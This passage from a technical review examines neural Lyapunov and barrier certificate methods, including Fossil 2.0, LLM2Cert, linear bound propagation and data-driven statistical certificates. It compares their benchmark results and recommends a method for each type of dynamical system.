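Checking only the positive orthant also falls short of proving asymptotic stability, because the origin is a corner of the orthant and asymptotic stability concerns small displacements from the origin in every direction, including those with negative coordinates. On systems A, B and D, the check still proves something about trajectories that start in the orthant, because they stay in it. A sublevel set that fits inside the checked part of the orthant is safe for starting states in that part.

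On system C, trajectories leave the orthant. At the state (1, 1, 0), z' = −1.5, so z becomes negative immediately. Near the origin, y and z oscillate around zero as they decay, so only trajectories with y = z = 0 can approach the origin without leaving the orthant. Once a trajectory is outside, the check does not rule out V rising again.

The origin of system C is stable all the same. With V = x² + y² + z²,

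V-dot = −2x² − 4y² − yz − 2z² + 0.2xy³,

which is negative in every direction close to the origin. But this has to be shown with a check that surrounds the origin. The reported radius of 1,000, on the orthant alone, doesn't establish it. To certify stability with the method, a user should choose a full ball, as Abate and colleagues did in their first experiment.

### Certifying a set of starting states

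A user who has a valid V on a ball of radius γ can find the guaranteed set by calculating the smallest value of V on the ball's surface, as Kaslik, Balint and Balint do in *Methods for determination and approximation of the domain of attraction*. A trajectory that starts inside the ball at a lower value can't reach the surface, because V would have to rise on the way. For a quadratic V = xᵀPx, the smallest value on the surface is γ² times the smallest eigenvalue of P. In the example above, that eigenvalue is 1, which gives the level of 10,000.

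For deeper networks, the solver can do this with a third check, in addition to the two on V and V-dot, of whether any x on the surface of the ball has V(x) ≤ β. If none does, the part of the ball where V ≤ β is a guaranteed set, and the user can try a larger β. *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) includes this boundary condition in its verification and warns that the Lyapunov conditions alone do not make a set a domain of attraction. More recent methods also check containment, including the one in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026). Systems that move in discrete steps can jump across the boundary, so *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses a larger outer region that contains every state the system can reach in one step.

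This calculation measures only the set that the chosen V gives, so if that set is too small, the user needs a different V. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) therefore aims to choose V and the level together.

Fossil 2.0 lets the user specify in advance a set of starting states that the certificate must cover. In their paper on the tool, Edwards and colleagues call this "a different problem" from stability and give it a separate type of certificate. Fossil must find a V and a level β such that the sublevel set V ≤ β contains the whole starting set and the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout that sublevel set. It estimates β from sample points in the starting set, and the solver then verifies both requirements.

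The sublevel set must also be bounded, which the definition by Edwards and colleagues leaves implicit. System B shows why this matters. The function

V = x²/(1 + x²) + y²

is positive and has a negative derivative everywhere in the plane except at the origin. The point (2, 1) lies in the sublevel set V ≤ 1.8, yet its trajectory still escapes to infinity, while V falls from 1.8 towards 1.5. This is possible because the first term never reaches 1, so the sublevel set extends to infinity along the x-axis. Networks built from bounded activation functions, such as tanh, can have the same defect. A user of such a network should confirm that the sublevel set lies inside a bounded domain.

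Edwards and colleagues tested the new certificate on system B. The starting set was two discs, one of radius 0.1 around (−1, 1) and one of radius 0.2 around (1, −1). Every state in these discs has xy < 0 and so converges. With five neurons that compute the square of tanh, Fossil succeeded in five of ten runs, the lowest success rate in their tests. The successful runs took 1.17 seconds on average. They attributed the difficulty to the dynamics, which they said have only a non-polynomial global Lyapunov function.

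A certificate for these two discs doesn't have to be global, though, and a simple polynomial is enough. The function V = x² + xy + y² stays below 1.31 on both discs, and its derivative is

V-dot = −2V + 4x³y + 2x²y².

On the set V ≤ 1.31, the last two terms never add up to much more than V, which is too little to cancel the −2V term, so V-dot is negative everywhere except at the origin. A single layer of two square neurons can compute this V exactly, so the failed runs probably failed more because of the choice of network or the training than because of the system.

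## Choosing a method now: adoption, outside tests and alternatives

Anyone applying the 2020 method today will probably use Fossil, the software developed from it. Abate, Ahmed, Giacobbe and Peruffo released the first version in 2021 with Alec Edwards. It searched for Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates, which prove that a system never enters an unsafe set. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate later rewrote much of the code as Fossil 2.0, which can also design controllers and handle systems that move in discrete steps.

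### What Fossil 2.0 can do

Fossil 2.0 can prove seven properties. Three are stability, safety and convergence from a given set of starting states. The other four combine reaching or converging to a target with avoiding an unsafe set, and two of these also require the system to remain in a final set. The names are easy to misread. For example, "reach while avoid" covers a trajectory only until it reaches the target, after which it may leave and enter the unsafe set. A user who needs the system to remain in a final set has to choose one of the two properties that require it.

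To design a controller, Fossil trains a second network as the controller alongside the certificate, and the solver checks the system with that controller in place. Edwards and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum that had to reach a small box around the upright position and remain near it. Fossil found a controller and a proof in 50 seconds. The pendulum had two control inputs, one of which changed the angle directly. A motor's torque can't do that, so a real pendulum would be a harder test.

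Edwards and colleagues ran each of their 17 benchmarks ten times. Fossil succeeded in all ten runs on twelve benchmarks, in nine runs on four, and in seven on the last. They also compared the new version of Fossil with the old one on four older benchmarks. The success rate rose from 10% to 100% on one safety problem and from 50% to 100% on the other. It stayed at 100% and 90% on the two stability problems.

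The benchmark with seven successes was a safety problem with eight variables. The successful runs averaged 124 seconds, about a quarter of it spent on training. The other 16 benchmarks have two or three variables, and none averaged more than 43 seconds. The eight-variable network used linear activations, so its certificate was a linear function, which is about the easiest kind for a solver to check. A linear function can't be a Lyapunov function, because it is negative on one side of the origin. The result is therefore weak evidence that Fossil could prove stability in eight dimensions.

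The high success rates also depend on the choice of network. Edwards and colleagues list a different size and activation function for nearly every benchmark, and a user with a new system has to guess both.

### Other uses of the loop

In *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, Huang, Li and Yin (2026) apply the same loop to systems that switch between several sets of equations, as a walking robot does when a foot lands. The 2020 paper didn't cover such systems. They train one function Vᵢ for each mode i. Each must satisfy the Lyapunov conditions in its own mode, and wherever the system may switch from mode i to mode j, Vⱼ must be lower than Vᵢ. The solver dReal looks for a state that breaks any of these conditions. They leave out a ball around the equilibrium, so the result is practical stability.

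According to their theorem, every trajectory that starts in the checked region converges. With only one mode, this is the claim that system B in the 2020 benchmarks contradicts, so it can't hold in general. A safer reading is that a trajectory starting in mode i converges if Vᵢ is at most some level c at its starting point and every mode's sublevel set at level c fits inside the region.

Debauche, Edwards and colleagues (2025) apply the loop to discrete-time linear switched systems in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Stability Certificates for Linear Switched Systems*. When the loop fails, they use an extra step to try to extract a valid Lyapunov function from the network.

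*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* extends the loop to systems whose equations are unknown. The method first estimates the equations from measurements, then trains a controller and a Lyapunov function for the estimated model. The proof is only as reliable as the estimate. The user must know a list of functions that the true equations combine, and noisy measurements require stricter conditions on the Lyapunov function.

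### Giacobbe's case for neural certificates

In *Neural certificates*, a talk at an Oxford seminar, Giacobbe (2025) proposed applying this approach well beyond control engineering, by training networks on simulated runs of software, probabilistic systems and controllers and then validating them with symbolic reasoning. The proposal relies on the observation that "checking a correctness certificate is much simpler than finding one". If so, a powerful but unreliable learner can find the certificate, leaving an exact checker with the easier task of verifying it.

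The observation is reasonable, since finding a certificate includes checking it. But checking can still take a lot of computation, as it did for the three-variable systems in the 2020 benchmarks.

Giacobbe now applies the idea to AI safety. A University of Birmingham profile lists five projects, four with funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. One project ran from September 2024 to September 2026 and concerned supermartingale certificates, the counterpart of Lyapunov functions for systems with random behaviour. These certificates have to decrease only on average. Another project, on verifying AI safety at the hardware level, runs until February 2027.

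The supermartingale project is part of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme in which AI controllers would come with proof certificates. A certificate is an easily checked argument that the controller meets its specification in a given model of the world. Abate leads another project in the programme, on certifying AI agents.

Giacobbe also heads Zeroth Research, a non-profit in Birmingham that develops software for producing and checking such certificates. ARIA has provided £1,168,007 for the project, according to its Manifund funding page, *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*. The team's biggest challenge, according to the page, is the "curse of dimensionality", which also limits Fossil. The systems that matter for AI safety have far more than eight variables.

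### How Fossil did in outside tests

Two groups have tested Fossil 2.0 against other methods, and it did much worse than in its developers' own tests. Neither group ran the 2020 prototype, so their scores don't directly measure its performance.

In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to produce a formula for a Lyapunov function from a system's equations. They compared these models with Fossil and other tools on four sets of polynomial systems. Fossil solved 32% of a set that SOSTOOLS can solve, 42% and 12% of two sets built with a similar solver, and 10% of a set built backwards from known Lyapunov functions. The best all-round transformer solved between 83% and 99% of each set. On randomly generated systems, many of which may have no Lyapunov function, Fossil solved at most 1% and the best transformers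 solved 10% to 13%.

Alfarano and colleagues looked for Lyapunov functions valid on the whole space, whereas Fossil looks for one valid on a bounded domain. They suggested that this difference might explain the low scores, but it can't be the full explanation if a bounded result counted as a success, because a global Lyapunov function also works on any bounded domain.

Their definition also differs in allowing V-dot to be zero away from the origin. The system x' = y, y' = −x passes with V = x² + y², although its trajectories circle the origin forever. Fossil requires V-dot to be negative, so it could never certify this system. Their backward method can easily produce systems with such a V, so some of the test problems may have been impossible for Fossil.

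Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), including Abate, report a newer test in *LLM2Cert*. They ran each tool only on systems it supports, and counted what it could prove under its own conditions as well as under the exact ones. They collected 233 entries from 15 papers and an existing benchmark, removed duplicates and near-duplicates to leave 80 systems, and added 25 harder ones. The tasks cover stability, regions of attraction, invariant sets and safety. Each method had 40 minutes per system.

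In their own method, also called LLM2Cert, a language model proposes a formula for the certificate. SMT solvers then try to prove each condition, and if they can't, the language model tries to write a proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the language model, which can propose up to five candidates.

Fossil 2.0 could accept 49 of the 105 problems and solved 8 of them under its usual relaxations, such as leaving out a ball around the origin. Under the exact conditions, 5 of the 8 certificates passed, and the solver's result on the other 3 was inconclusive. LLM2Cert solved 38 of the same 49 problems under the exact conditions.

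Fossil's developers had reported success rates near 100%, but on benchmarks for which they had chosen suitable networks. The new collection is a better guide to what a user can expect on an unfamiliar system, though Fossil's score still depends on the network and solver settings the testers choose as well as on the algorithm.

### Searching or checking?

A run can fail because the learner found no good candidate or because the solver couldn't check one. To separate these causes, Cao and colleagues took the 81 certificates that their full method had proved and gave them to the solvers alone and to Lean alone. Each had up to 15 minutes per condition.

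| Checker | Polynomial systems | Mean time | Non-polynomial systems | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMT solvers only | 41 of 41 | 1.65 s | 18 of 40 | 8.30 s |
| Lean only | 30 of 41 | 512 s | 34 of 40 | 638 s |

The means cover only the successful checks. The template method of Ahmed and colleagues works only on polynomial systems, and it solved none of the eight it could accept. LLM2Cert solved all eight with certificates that the solvers could check, so the template method's obstacle on these systems was finding a good candidate rather than checking it.

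The solvers failed to prove more than half of a set of correct certificates for non-polynomial systems. Extra time hardly helped, since raising the limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per condition increased the number proved from 58 to 59 across all 81 certificates.

The perfect score on polynomial systems doesn't show how often solvers fail on polynomials in general, because the test left out any certificate that the full method had failed to prove. A language model also tends to write short formulas with simple coefficients, which are easier for an exact solver to check than a trained network's long decimals.

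One of the examples shows what goes wrong outside polynomials. A system with a cosine in its equations had to avoid an unsafe disc, and the domain was the whole plane. Z3 and a solver called Yices don't support the cosine, dReal needs bounded variables, and the fourth solver, cvc5, ran out of time. The unproved condition was that the barrier function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂² increases along trajectories at every point of the unit circle. Its derivative is

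2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, the first two terms add up to at least 1 and the third is at least −0.7. The last term can't be negative, because a cosine is never below −1, so the derivative is at least 0.3. The language model completed this proof in Lean on its third attempt.

A Lean proof is exact, so it needs no tolerance δ and no excluded ball around the origin. But Lean took minutes where the solvers took seconds, and it failed on 11 polynomial certificates that the solvers proved. LLM2Cert therefore uses Lean only where the solvers are unsuitable or have failed.

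### Checking larger networks with linear bounds

If the certificate is a large network with tanh activations rather than a short formula, linear bound propagation can replace the SMT solver. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to control barrier functions, which prove that some allowed control input can always keep the system safe.

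The method cuts the region into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions. On each simplex, it computes linear functions that lie above and below the network, its gradient and the system's equations. These give a linear lower bound on the quantity that has to be non-negative. A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so the method only needs to check the bound there. If the bounds are too loose to prove or refute the condition, the method splits the simplex by dividing its longest edge and tries again.

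Vertovec and colleagues ran their method and dReal on the same trained networks. On two networks with two layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.66 and 5.83 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. On two others, one of them with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, their method took 25 and 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. In the slowest of their six runs, the method took 36 minutes and examined about three million pieces. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so the method handles large networks much better than systems with many variables.

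These results don't carry over directly to Lyapunov functions. The bounds need the most splitting where the condition is close to zero, and V-dot is zero at the origin. Near the origin, −V-dot typically grows like the square of the distance, so a linear lower bound can't be positive all the way in to the origin, and the splitting would never end. A user would have to treat a small ball around the origin separately, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* does for SMT solvers.

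### Statistical guarantees without a solver

Another option is to accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) trains a certificate on sampled trajectories and then bounds the probability that it fails on a new trajectory. The method needs neither a solver nor the system's equations, only trajectories from randomly chosen starting states.

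The simplest guarantee of this kind involves no certificate. If 1,000 independent trajectories all reach a target, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of new trajectories will miss it. A certificate trained on those trajectories needs a more careful calculation, because it was fitted to the same data used to judge it. Rickard and colleagues look for a small subset of the trajectories that would have led to the same certificate. A smaller subset gives a stronger guarantee. Their bound scales much better with the number of variables than an earlier one that grew exponentially.

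The guarantee holds only for starting states drawn from the same distribution as the samples. A rare but dangerous starting state can go unnoticed. The method also covers only a fixed number of time steps, so it can show that a system reaches a target or stays safe within that time, but not that it is asymptotically stable. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) presents this work as a way to reach larger systems and writes that the field still has an "acute need for scalable solutions" and for well-maintained tools beyond Fossil.

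### Which method for which system

The best starting point depends mainly on the form of the equations.

| System | Try first | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Solve PA + AᵀP = −Q | Global asymptotic stability |
| Polynomial, few variables | A formula from a language model, checked with Z3; then Fossil with square activations | Asymptotic stability |
| Sines, exponentials or similar terms, bounded domain | Fossil with dReal | Practical stability |
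| The same terms, when the proof must be exact or the domain is unbounded | A formula from a language model, with a Lean proof | Asymptotic stability |
| Few variables, with a large network as barrier function | Linear bound propagation | Safety |
| Unknown equations, but plenty of trajectories | Statistical certificate | Probable safety or reachability over a fixed time |

For polynomial systems, the language model is the first method to try because of its results in the *LLM2Cert* test. Fossil is worth trying when the language model fails, since the established tools together solved two systems that LLM2Cert did not. A user can also have Z3 check a candidate produced by SOSTOOLS or calculated by hand.

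These tests give little reason to expect Fossil to succeed on polynomial systems with more than about three variables. The solver has the best chance if the degree of V is kept low. For non-polynomial systems, it makes sense to look for a short formula before training a large network, because a person or a language model may be able to prove that the formula is valid even if a solver cannot.
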